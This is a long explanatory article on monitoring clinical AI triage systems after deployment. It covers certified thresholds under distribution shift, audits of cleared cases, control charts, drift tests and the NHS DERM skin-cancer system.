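All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that someone who shuffled the two together could not tell them apart statistically. The only risk is then an unlucky sample, which the mathematics accounts for. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to receive sicker patients, the guarantee no longer applies, but the cut-off remains in use and may still be labelled "certified".

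### What happens when the cases change

If only the prevalence has changed, an operator can correct for it by reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mix. Each case gets the weight

new share of its class ÷ old share of its class.

When prevalence rises from 5% to 15%, serious cases get a weight of 3 and harmless ones about 0.89. One way to apply the weights is to keep every serious case and a random 30% of the harmless ones. A sample of 1,180 cases then shrinks to about 390, so the confidence bound becomes wider just when the operator needs it. (A cut-off based on sensitivity needs no such correction.)

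Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on models that sort users' requests by what the user is asking for. The target was a precision of 0.90, meaning 90% of the answers the model gave should be right. About 6% of requests in the main data fitted none of the categories, so any answer to them was wrong. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision at the old threshold fell to 0.753.

| Response to the change | Precision | Coverage |
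|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with the exact new shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighting with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting with the exact shares restored the guarantee, but the model then answered fewer than half of the requests. Operators rarely know the exact shares, and when the shares were estimated, precision stayed below the target.

Reweighting cannot help if the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, because the change doesn't show in the inputs. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the models' confident right answers into wrong ones. With 5% of them changed, using new labelled cases brought precision back to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage, to 0.517. With 10% changed, no threshold passed in any run. This is expected because even a model that had been right on all its confident answers would now be right on only 90% of them, which leaves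 no margin above the target.

An operator who plans to recalibrate when something goes wrong must first notice the problem. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

Zhou and Wang studied another common change, the arrival of cases from groups absent from the calibration data. They simulated six groups with different error rates and scores, and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the error limit. When all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data, certified thresholds exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three the test data, thresholds from the same methods exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials.

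They then computed a separate threshold for each calibration group and applied the strictest one to every case. With a 10% error limit and exact confidence bounds, this reduced failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but it did so by cutting coverage from 0.62 to 0.02, so the system answered almost nothing. With a 20% limit, coverage fell proportionally less, from 0.90 to 0.28. Part of the loss in coverage came from dividing the data, which left few calibration cases in each group.

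Even the strictest threshold is not guaranteed to hold for an untested group. In a separate experiment on detecting AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang set thresholds using images from four image generators and tested them on three others. With a 20% error limit, the certified threshold never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Anyone who chooses a safety margin without knowing which groups will arrive is partly guessing how hard those groups will be.

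### Conformal triage at a single hospital

The natural response is to recalibrate at every hospital. Conformal triage does this without retraining the model. It uses local cases with known outcomes to determine which answers, "serious" or "harmless", are plausible for each new case. If only "harmless" is plausible, the system clears the case. Otherwise a person reviews it.

The results depend on what the guarantee covers. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied models that predict death within two years of a lung cancer diagnosis to a different set of 123 patients, 28 of whom died in that time. They repeatedly split these patients into three parts: one to correct the model for the lower local death rate, one to calibrate the cut-offs, and one to test the result. The target error was 10%. The table shows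 the average results for the model that used clinical data.

| Method | Patients sent to review | Share of deaths among cleared patients, out of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One calibration for all patients, uncorrected | 100% | 0% |
| One calibration for all patients, corrected for prevalence | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate calibration for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction seemed to save much work, but the system cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The usual measure of success, how often the true outcome is among the plausible answers, barely changed, from 91.7% of patients before the correction to 91.0% after. A 90% guarantee across all patients allows errors on 10% of them, and those errors can fall almost entirely on the 22.8% who died, so the guarantee may cover as few as 56% of the patients who died. At the 5% prevalence in the worked example, a 95% guarantee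 protects nobody, because a system can meet it by clearing every case.

Calibrating separately on the patients who died avoids this problem, but with a 10% target, the method can clear almost nobody unless the calibration sample includes at least nine deaths. Samples of 31 patients included seven deaths on average, and 77% of the samples had fewer than nine. A hospital with this death rate would need a sample of 55 patients to have a 90% chance of including at least nine deaths.

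More patients would not have solved every problem, however. With 61 calibration patients, the method almost always had enough deaths but still sent 85% of patients to review, while clearing 6.6% of those who died. This suggests that the model itself did not distinguish well between patients who died and those who survived. The study covers only one small set of past patients, and the prevalence correction made almost no difference for a second model, based on scans. But the central problem is arithmetical and would arise wherever serious cases are rare. A hospital that recalibrates should therefore check sensitivity on local serious cases, even if the method provides an overall guarantee.

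### Refusing to certify, and updating only when it helps

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing a threshold that meets both an error limit and a minimum coverage. Without the coverage requirement, a threshold could meet the error limit by having the AI answer almost nothing. The method uses labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled cases from the new one, and either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or reports that it can't.

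They tested the method on two language models that answered questions about text. The labelled questions came from one collection, and the new ones were about news articles. The models had to answer at least 60% of the new questions, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. In 2,000 attempts, the method never approved a threshold. A simpler method with no guarantee approved one for the weaker model in 99.9% of attempts, and 27.8% of the resulting answers were wrong.

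The refusals were justified. A later check against the true answers showed that the weaker model could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and the stronger one about 21%. But this is weak evidence that the method can detect an impossible task, because it almost never certifies a threshold. In simulations, it certified one in 8 of 1,024 settings, while a version given the exact change in inputs did so in 583. Neither version ever certified a threshold that broke the limits. In one comparison, the version that had to estimate the change needed 64 times as much data to certify thresholds reliably, though other differences between the two versions account for part of that. The method also assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes.

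A refusal is still useful if the operator learns what to do next. If there is too little data, collecting more may help. If the model can't reach the required coverage at any threshold, the operator needs a better model or a less ambitious target.

SHIFT-JEV applies similar caution to updating a model. Saeed and colleagues retrain the model when labelled cases arrive from a new setting, then compare the old and new versions on cases held back from training. They keep the update only if it improves accuracy on the new cases by more than chance would readily explain and lowers accuracy on the old ones by no more than 5 percentage points. Otherwise they restore the previous version. They then certify a new threshold for each setting.

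With the smaller of two models, the method reached 70.5% accuracy and beat every alternative in every run. With the larger model, it was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than the alternatives because the test rejected some useful updates. The researchers conclude that most of the accuracy gains came from how they retrained the model, and that the test mainly blocked useless updates. A hospital may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to avoid an update that makes things worse.

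Certified thresholds gave only partial protection in the same study. With a 10% limit, the error rate under these thresholds exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data when they used a score trained to predict errors, and in 5 to 15 when they used the model's plain confidence. With a 5% limit, the full system declined to answer nearly everything because its calibration samples were too small to prove such a low error rate.

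### What a cautious margin costs

An operator can also set the threshold lower than the current data require. Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on familiar data and another on deliberately different data, and found that using the stricter of the two gave the fewest failures. For the larger model with a 10% limit, this reduced failures from 6 to 2 of 27 tests and coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this only after analysing their results, so it needs confirmation, but a loss of 7.4 percentage points is far smaller than the near-total loss of coverage that Zhou and Wang found.

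The worked example shows how the burden grows. It assumes that the scores of serious and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a later change lowers the scores of serious cases enough to reduce sensitivity from 98% to 90% at the original cut-off. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 cases if the operator had started with a more cautious cut-off.

| Starting sensitivity | Cases deferred at the start | Misses before the change | Misses after the change |
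|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5,240 | 10 | 50 |
| 99% | 6,270 | 5 | 30 |
| 99.5% | 7,140 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 99.8% | 7,910 | 1 | 10 |

The operator would have to defer 79% of cases from the start, instead of 52%, to have only 10 misses after the change. Before the change, moving from 98% to 99% requires about 205 extra reviews for each miss avoided, and moving from 99% to 99.5% requires about 350. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, both steps are worthwhile even if nothing changes. If it is as bad as 100, the margin makes sense only if the operator thinks a harmful change is fairly likely.

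These figures hold only if reviewers remain as accurate as before. The team in the earlier queueing example could handle 5,500 cases a month, so even the first step would overwhelm it. Reviewers who hurry to keep up could easily miss more serious cases than the five they receive because of the lower cut-off. An operator should therefore add reviewers before adding a margin, or keep the margin within what the current staff can handle.

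For a change with a known date, such as the arrival of a new scanner, deferring every affected case for a while adds less work than a permanent margin. Deferring everything from the new scanner until it has produced 59 serious cases takes about 1,180 reviews at 5% prevalence. The system would have deferred just over half of these anyway, so the one-time extra work is about 560 reviews. Raising the starting sensitivity from 98% to 99% adds about 1,030 reviews for every 10,000 cases, indefinitely. Temporary deferral works less well where outcomes take months or years to emerge, and it can't help with gradual drift, which has no starting date. A permanent margin is most useful against gradual drift, and it should cover as much drift as the operator could plausibly miss before the next check.

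## Finding the misses among cases no human reviewed

To check whether a threshold still works, an operator has to know how many serious cases the AI is clearing. Nobody collects that information in normal operation, because reviewers establish the right answer only for deferred cases, and every miss is among the cleared ones. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which the system's own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

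Accuracy figures calculated only from cases with known outcomes suffer from verification bias. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) cites 1983 work on diagnostic tests as one of the earliest descriptions of this bias. Patients who test positive may have a biopsy, which settles whether they have the disease, but patients who test negative often have no biopsy, so a false negative may never be discovered.

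In the worked example, reviewers find 490 serious cases among the deferred ones. An operator who counts only cases with a known answer would calculate a sensitivity of 100% (490 out of 490), although the true figure is 98%. If the true figure then fell to 90%, the operator would still calculate 100% (450 out of 450). Even if half of the misses came to light later, the calculated sensitivity would fall only from 99% to 95%.

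Staff can estimate how many serious cases the AI missed by establishing the outcome for a random sample of cleared cases. If they check one cleared case in 20, each miss they find represents about 20. If they find two misses, and the deferred cases include 450 serious ones, then the AI missed about 40 of roughly 490 serious cases, an estimated sensitivity of 92%.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

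Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital, and a doctor prevents the readmission by arranging an early follow-up appointment. The prediction was right, but it looks like a false alarm in the record. Researchers call this performativity.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues studied the effect of selective follow-up with a simulated model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. If doctors mostly follow up the patients the model rates as high-risk, its high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are and its low-risk predictions look more accurate. Patients left without follow-up tend to be healthier, so their outcomes make the whole low-risk group look healthier than it is. A deferral system has the same problem if staff call back and treat the cleared patients who worry them most,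 because those patients may then never appear in the records as misses.

One correction is to give more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. If only one in ten patients of that kind goes untreated, each untreated patient counts as ten. The method becomes unstable when doctors treat nearly everyone of that kind, and it fails when they treat all of them.

The researchers compared several monitors on simulated data in which the model suddenly became less accurate. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to sound an alarm when the change affected all patients, but it could be one of the slowest when the change affected only some. Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, the most powerful one checked whether the model's predicted risks had become too extreme for any group of patients. Partly randomising who got follow-up sped up detection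 in some situations and slowed it in others, so it may not be worth the trouble for a hospital.

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method that uses only untreated patients. It compares the outcomes of patients with the same predicted risk over time, instead of averaging over everyone. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. A doctor who chooses the sickest-looking patients for treatment breaks that assumption, but the method can still detect a change if the resulting bias stays constant.

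In their main simulations, detection took longer when doctors followed the model more closely. When doctors trusted the model most, a monitor that relied on weighting never detected the decline. The researchers also tried their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from a San Francisco hospital. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm sounded in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed who had surgery, but the researchers could not tell from the alarm which change was responsible.

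### How many cleared cases to audit

An audit sample avoids most of these difficulties because people check cleared cases chosen at random. But misses are rare, so reviewers find few of them. In the worked example, reviewers who check 5% of a month's 4,760 cleared cases, or 238, should find 0.5 misses on average. If sensitivity has fallen to 90%, they should find 2.5 in a sample of 240.

Suppose the operator investigates whenever the sample contains at least two misses. If the expected number is m, the chance of this is approximately

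1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m).

Investigating after two misses gives a 9% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and a 71% chance of catching the fall in any given month after it happens. Investigating after a single miss would raise the chance of catching the fall to 92%, but 39% of normal months would set off a false alarm. Waiting for three misses would cut false alarms to 1% of normal months, but the chance of catching the fall would drop to 46%.

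Even a 9% monthly false-alarm rate gives a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A month with no misses is not very reassuring, because zero out of 238 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.3%, and the rate after the fall is 1.04%. Larger samples help with both problems.

| Audit | Reviews | Misses that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
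| 5% of one month | 240 | 2 | 9% | 71% |
| 10% of one month | 480 | 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 20% of one month | 960 | 5 | 5% | 97% |
| 5% a month, pooled over three months | 720 | 4 | 7% | 94% |

Pooling requires no extra reviews. Three separate monthly checks would detect the fall 98% of the time, but with a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. However, pooling delays detection, and after the fall the system misses about 40 more serious cases each month than before.

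A running total, known as a CUSUM chart, removes the need to fix the length of the pooling period. Both 2024 studies use versions of it. If the highest acceptable miss rate is 0.5%, each harmless case in the audit subtracts 0.005 from the total and each miss adds 0.995. With 240 reviews a month, the total normally tends to fall by about 0.7 a month, and after the fall in sensitivity it tends to rise by about 1.3 a month. The chart counts from whichever starting point gives the highest total up to the present, so a long run of good months can't cancel out a recent decline.

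Sampling more heavily near the threshold can also help, because misses are more common there. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the 20% of cleared cases closest to the threshold contain 47% of the misses in normal running and 38% after the fall. An operator could take 180 of the 240 reviews from that group and 60 from the rest. An alarm set at three misses would then give false alarms in 8% of months and detect the fall 76% of the time, a modest improvement on the random sample.

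The improvement depends on the new misses having scores near the threshold. If a new scanner produced 40 extra misses that all had very low scores, the same sample would catch the problem only 22% of the time, compared with 71% for a random sample. Models can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar cases, so a large part of any audit should be random.

If auditors wrongly call 1% of harmless cases serious, they will report about 2.4 false misses a month, and an alarm set at two misses will sound in most normal months. Someone should therefore confirm each apparent miss with a better test before counting it. The audit also needs separate staff time. In the earlier queueing example, where the team was already close to its limit, adding 238 audit cases to the queue would raise the average time to a decision from just under 3 hours to about 33 hours.

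### What outcome records can reveal

If an organisation already records the outcome of every case, software can search for misses in far more cases than people could review. The largest example here comes from the Emergency Severity Index, which nurses in most American emergency departments use to sort arriving patients from level I (most urgent) to level V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) checked 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020.

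The researchers first defined a miss using information in the records. Five doctors and three nurses ranked emergency treatments by how critical they were. The top rank included putting a patient on a ventilator or admitting them to intensive care within an hour of arrival. If a patient at level III, the middle level, later received a treatment from either of the top two ranks, the software counted the visit as under-triaged, meaning the nurse had rated it as less urgent than it was. Clinicians then reviewed 200 records without knowing how the software had classified them, and they agreed with it 96% of the time.

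By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits. That rate is low partly because most visits are not critical. Among patients who needed a treatment from the top two ranks, nurses had placed only 65.9% in the two most urgent levels. The 3.3% also includes many less serious errors, such as patients who needed more tests than expected. The researchers counted about a third of the under-triaged visits, or 1.1% of all visits, as clinically meaningful.

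The dataset was large enough to show where the errors were concentrated. Under-triage was three times as common at some hospitals as at others. After adjustment for other factors, the risk was 18% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 30% higher for patients taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs. One suggestion was to flag those drugs to the triage nurse. A sample of 200 visits would contain six or seven under-triaged patients, far too few to find such patterns.

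Treatment records are an imperfect guide to who was seriously ill. A patient who unexpectedly got worse after triage counts as a triage error even if the nurse's decision was reasonable, while a patient whose stroke nobody noticed may have received no critical treatment and would then count as correctly triaged. The method also suits triage better than clearance, because a patient with a low triage level still sees a doctor, who can discover the mistake. A case cleared by an AI may leave no further record.

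### How DERM clears skin lesions

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is one of the best-documented systems that can clear patients by itself. The London company Skin Analytics makes it, and hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) use it for patients whose family doctors have urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer.

A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. Some lesions go straight to a dermatologist, including those under nails, on palms or soles, or too large for the lens. DERM labels the others as one of three types of skin cancer, one of two pre-cancerous conditions, an atypical mole or benign. Each dangerous condition has its own threshold, and DERM reports the most dangerous one whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless explanation is more likely. Patients can be discharged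 from the urgent pathway only if all their lesions are labelled benign. Everyone else goes to a hospital dermatologist.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) describes DERM's use in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. The company had set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas (the deadliest common skin cancer) and squamous cell carcinomas, and 90% of the less dangerous conditions. In April 2022 it replaced version A with version B, which it expected to clear more benign lesions without missing more cancers.

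| | Birmingham, A | Birmingham, B | West Suffolk, A | West Suffolk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled as cancer | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Cancers, pre-cancers and atypical moles deferred | 93.4% | 87.4% | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Benign lesions cleared | 49.4% | 73.4% | 40.7% | 70.1% |
| Patients eligible for discharge | 26.8% | 41.2% | 17.8% | 25.4% |

The update greatly increased specificity without reducing sensitivity for cancer. But version B cleared more pre-cancerous lesions and atypical moles (second row). Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm delaying their treatment would do.

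### The argument over removing the second reader

During this period, dermatologists working with Skin Analytics acted as second readers, checking every patient DERM had marked for discharge. They overruled DERM for 1,317 of 3,344 patients and sent them to the hospital. Hospital dermatologists found 12 cancers among the patients version A would have discharged, and none among the 734 patients second readers had referred after version B marked them for discharge. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was strong enough to stop the second reads.

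Three of the six authors were employees of Skin Analytics and the other three were its clinical advisers. Five of the six held shares or share options. The company also paid for the study and took part in its design, analysis and writing.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) argued in a *Commentary* on the study that it did not support using DERM alone. DERM assessed only 75% of the 14,500 patients, and the study did not break down the reasons for excluding the rest. The study also left atypical moles out of its specificity figure for benign lesions. In Birmingham, version B classed only 40% of those moles as non-malignant, and telling them apart from melanoma is one of the harder tasks in diagnosing skin lesions.

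Their most serious objection was that cancers seemed to be missing from the later data. The share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk after the switch to version B. New software can't reduce the number of patients who have cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suggested that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

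Missing results would bias the sensitivity figure if they were more common among cleared patients than deferred ones. Patients whose lesions DERM had called benign might well have waited longer for a biopsy, so version B's perfect record may be partly an effect of timing. A change in who was referred could also explain some of the drop, although it would have had to happen at both hospitals.

There was even less information about the 1,049 patients whom both version B and the second reader had cleared. The main way to discover a missed cancer among them was for the patient to come back. None had returned with a cancer, but that can take a long time. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) identified 24 lesions with which patients returned after an AI assessment and discharge by a dermatologist. They returned after an average of 16 months, and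 11 of the lesions were cancers, although some may have developed in the meantime.

### Designing surveillance for DERM

Thomas and colleagues recommend keeping second reads until the software has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. They also recommend that the maker and the hospitals search for patients who return with the same lesion. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert investigates each missed cancer, and the company shares performance reports with hospitals every quarter.

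Once second reads stop, most of these measures depend on missed cancers coming to light by themselves. NHS England's report, prepared by the consultancy Edge Health, therefore adds an audit. Edge Health analysed 33,693 lesions and found that DERM had failed to flag 40 of 835 melanomas (4.8%) for review. Birmingham accounted for about a third of the lesions but 23 of the 40 missed melanomas, and the reason was not clear from the data.

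The report proposes a minimum negative predictive value of 99% for melanoma, based on studies of dermatologists, and puts DERM's at 99.8%. The 99% minimum is easy to meet because only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas. At that prevalence and with DERM's specificity for melanoma, software could miss about a third of melanomas and still reach 99%. The 99.8% figure also counts every lesion not labelled melanoma as cleared, including many that DERM had sent to a dermatologist for other reasons.

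In the proposed audit, dermatologists would review 660 cleared lesions every three, four or six months. Simulated audits took an average of 109 days to detect a fall in the negative predictive value to 98% when run every three months, and 280 days when run every six months. But at 98%, the software would miss about two-thirds of melanomas.

Detection is slow partly because the alarm rule tests whether the value is clearly below 99%. The alarm therefore sounds only at about 13 misses, in a sample that would normally contain one or two. With an alarm set at five misses, the same 660 reviews would catch a fall to 99% in about 79% of audits, with false alarms in about 1%. The sample is large enough to be useful, but the operator should compare the result with both the system's usual performance and the minimum standard.

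### The NICE decision and the 2026 figures

NICE, which advises the NHS on what treatments and technologies to use, then assessed DERM. The company supplied data on 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023 and reported a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. Only 27,747 of the lesions (32%) had been assessed in hospital services by a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes usable for calculating sensitivity.

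NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is weaker than evidence that it is equally sensitive. In one study, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97%, but the confidence intervals overlapped and nobody had tested whether the two were equivalent. The committee also heard that a human check of cleared lesions might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But using DERM alone could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that reach a dermatologist, and the NHS has too few dermatologists.

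The committee was particularly cautious about patients with black or brown skin. DERM had missed no cancers among them, but the data included very few cancers in this group. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 94 lesions from patients with the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and only one was a skin cancer.

After objections to the process, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which weighs likely benefits against risks that hospitals can manage while they collect more data. NICE then announced in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* that hospitals may use DERM for three years while more evidence is gathered, with or without a human check of the lesions it clears. Patients with black or brown skin must still have that check.

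*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a much larger sample of 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% across types of cancerous and pre-cancerous lesion. DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that looked suspicious enough to biopsy and turned out to be benign. All six authors work for or are affiliated with Skin Analytics.

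To avoid verification bias, the researchers had a dermatologist give every lesion in the study a second read. This removes much of the bias, but not all, because lesions that the dermatologist agreed were benign were usually not biopsied. A cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist missed would therefore count as a correct clearance. About 26,000 lesions (22.5%) had no final outcome, compared with 9,643 confirmed cancers of the three main types.

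The study concludes that DERM could safely be used without the second reader, but the data behind that conclusion exist only because a second reader was there. A hospital that discharges patients based on DERM alone will stop producing such data unless it keeps sending a random sample of cleared lesions to a dermatologist.

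## Warning signs, and what to do when they appear

Audits of cleared cases are the most direct way to find misses, but they are slow, and some outcomes take months to emerge. An operator can get earlier warning from four signals that don't depend on outcomes.

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | Changes that affect harmless cases, such as new equipment, and large changes in prevalence | A fall in sensitivity alone | Days to weeks |
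| Score distribution | The same changes, plus some that leave the deferral rate flat | Small changes among rare serious cases | Days for large changes, months for small ones |
| Input statistics | New machines, missing values, different patients | Changes in what the inputs mean | Hours to days |
| Disagreement among models | Individual cases that are hard or unusual | Errors that all the models share | At once for a single case, weeks for a trend |

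All four depend only on the inputs, so none can reveal a pure concept shift. They can supplement audits but not replace them.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that mark its normal variation, usually three standard deviations on either side of the average. Suppose the system in the worked example handles 2,500 cases a week and normally defers 52.4% of them. The average is 1,310 deferrals a week, and the standard deviation is √(2,500 × 0.524 × 0.476), or about 25. The limits are therefore 1,235 and 1,385, and a weekly count would fall outside them by chance about once in seven years.

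If prevalence rises from 5% to 15%, expected deferrals rise to 1,430 a week, and the chart has a 97% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. If sensitivity falls from 98% to 90% instead, expected deferrals fall only to 1,300. The chance of an alarm is about 0.5% a week, so the operator would wait nearly four years for one on average.

A CUSUM chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the deviations. After n weeks, the total shortfall is 10n deferrals and its standard deviation is 25√n, so the shortfall reaches three standard deviations after 56 weeks. By then the system has missed about 560 additional serious cases because of the fall.

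These figures are optimistic because they allow only for chance variation in the weekly count. Deferrals also vary with the season and with who refers patients, so an operator should set the limits from the system's own history. Those limits will usually be wider than the formula's.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares recent cases with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well. It measures the difference between the samples and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If the p-value is below a set limit (often 5%), the test flags a shift.

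Suppose four reference cases have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four new cases have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two groups of four, and only one puts the four highest in the new group. If nothing had changed, every division would be equally likely, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

For larger samples, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every possible score, it compares the share of each sample at or below that score, and it uses the largest gap. With n cases in each sample, the p-value is below 5% if the gap exceeds about

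1.36 × √(2/n),

which is 6.1 percentage points for n = 1,000. Suppose the share of cases scoring 0.1 or less rises from 20% to 29%, while the share below the deferral threshold stays at 47.6%. The deferral rate does not change, but the test reports a shift.

The test is still poor at detecting a fall in sensitivity. Only 5% of cases are serious, so if sensitivity falls to 90% because those cases get lower scores, as in the earlier bell-curve example, the largest gap is 1.5 percentage points. Each sample would need about 16,000 cases for a gap that small to reach the limit. With samples that large, the test will also detect harmless differences, such as slightly older patients in winter.

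Another problem with testing inputs is their number. An operator who tests 91 inputs separately at the 5% level will get four or five false alarms per check, on average, when nothing has changed. The operator can set a stricter limit for each input, which makes real changes harder to detect, or combine the inputs into one test.

### The Toronto hospital study

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tried a combined test on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

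Instead of testing each input, they compared the model's outputs in the two samples, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If k is the similarity between two outputs, then

MMD² = average k within the reference sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples.

The result is close to zero when outputs from different samples are as alike as outputs from the same sample. The researchers chose this method after comparing several on records they had artificially altered.

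The test detected shifts when patients were younger, when they came from nursing homes, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It also detected a shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. It found no shift between men and women, or after two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage.

The test detected no shift from COVID-19 when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long comparison period can average out a short disturbance, so an operator may need to run the test over both long and short periods.

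Because the researchers had the outcomes, they could check whether the shifts affected the model's performance. The changes in blood testing lowered its AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The move from community to academic hospitals lowered it by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but gave mixed results for younger ones. An operator who sees only the alarm can't tell whether the model has become worse or for which patients.

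Subasri and colleagues also simulated retraining the model whenever the test raised an alarm, and found that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that it raised the AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe, because an AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, yet they report scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for five major groups of diagnoses. The detection results are more credible, but they too come from old records, and no hospital acted on the alarms.

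### Stanford's monitor for brain bleeds

When models disagree about a case, the answer may be wrong. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which checks AI products that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Its five neural networks, trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans, run alongside the product, and software counts how many agree with the product's answer. A hospital doesn't need access to the product's internals, which makers rarely provide.

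The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, using a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one network disagreed with it and on 8.5% of those where all agreed. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning. But all five networks agreed with the product on nearly a quarter of its errors, mostly on scans with very small bleeds or features that look like bleeds.

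In triage, the scans that matter most are those the product calls clear. The published counts imply that it called 2,076 scans clear, 532 of which showed a bleed. If radiologists reviewed every such scan on which any network disagreed, they would read 1,112 scans and find 415 of the missed bleeds. The other 117 would be among the 964 unreviewed scans, or 12% of them. Bleeds were unusually common in this sample, at 45% of scans. At a prevalence of 5%, the same figures imply that 0.9% of unreviewed scans would contain a bleed.

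Fang and colleagues used a stricter rule, which flagged a clear result only if all five networks disagreed with it. At a prevalence of 30%, reviewing the flagged scans would improve accuracy by 3.4%, but 1.1% of cases would be reviewed needlessly. At 5%, accuracy would improve by 0.41% and 1.4% of cases would be reviewed needlessly, so they saw no net benefit.

That conclusion treats an error and a needless review as equally bad. At 5% prevalence, the rule causes three or four needless reviews for each missed bleed it corrects. Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile if a missed bleed is as bad as 100 reviews. However, the calculation assumes radiologists read every flagged scan correctly.

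The researchers suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but did not test this. A new scanner could cause the same errors in the product and all five networks, so agreement would stay high. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by members of the same team, nevertheless urges policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring after deployment.

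### Should monitoring be a formal test?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals mostly check AI by hand, at irregular intervals and after harm may already have occurred. They cite a 2024 review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That review looked for gaps in reporting, so some makers may have had unpublished plans.

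They propose replacing these irregular checks with hypothesis tests that have known error rates. The operator first tests whether the data have changed and, if so, whether the model performs worse. Let M₀ and M₁ be its performance before and after deployment, and τ the largest acceptable fall. The performance test then compares

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ with H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

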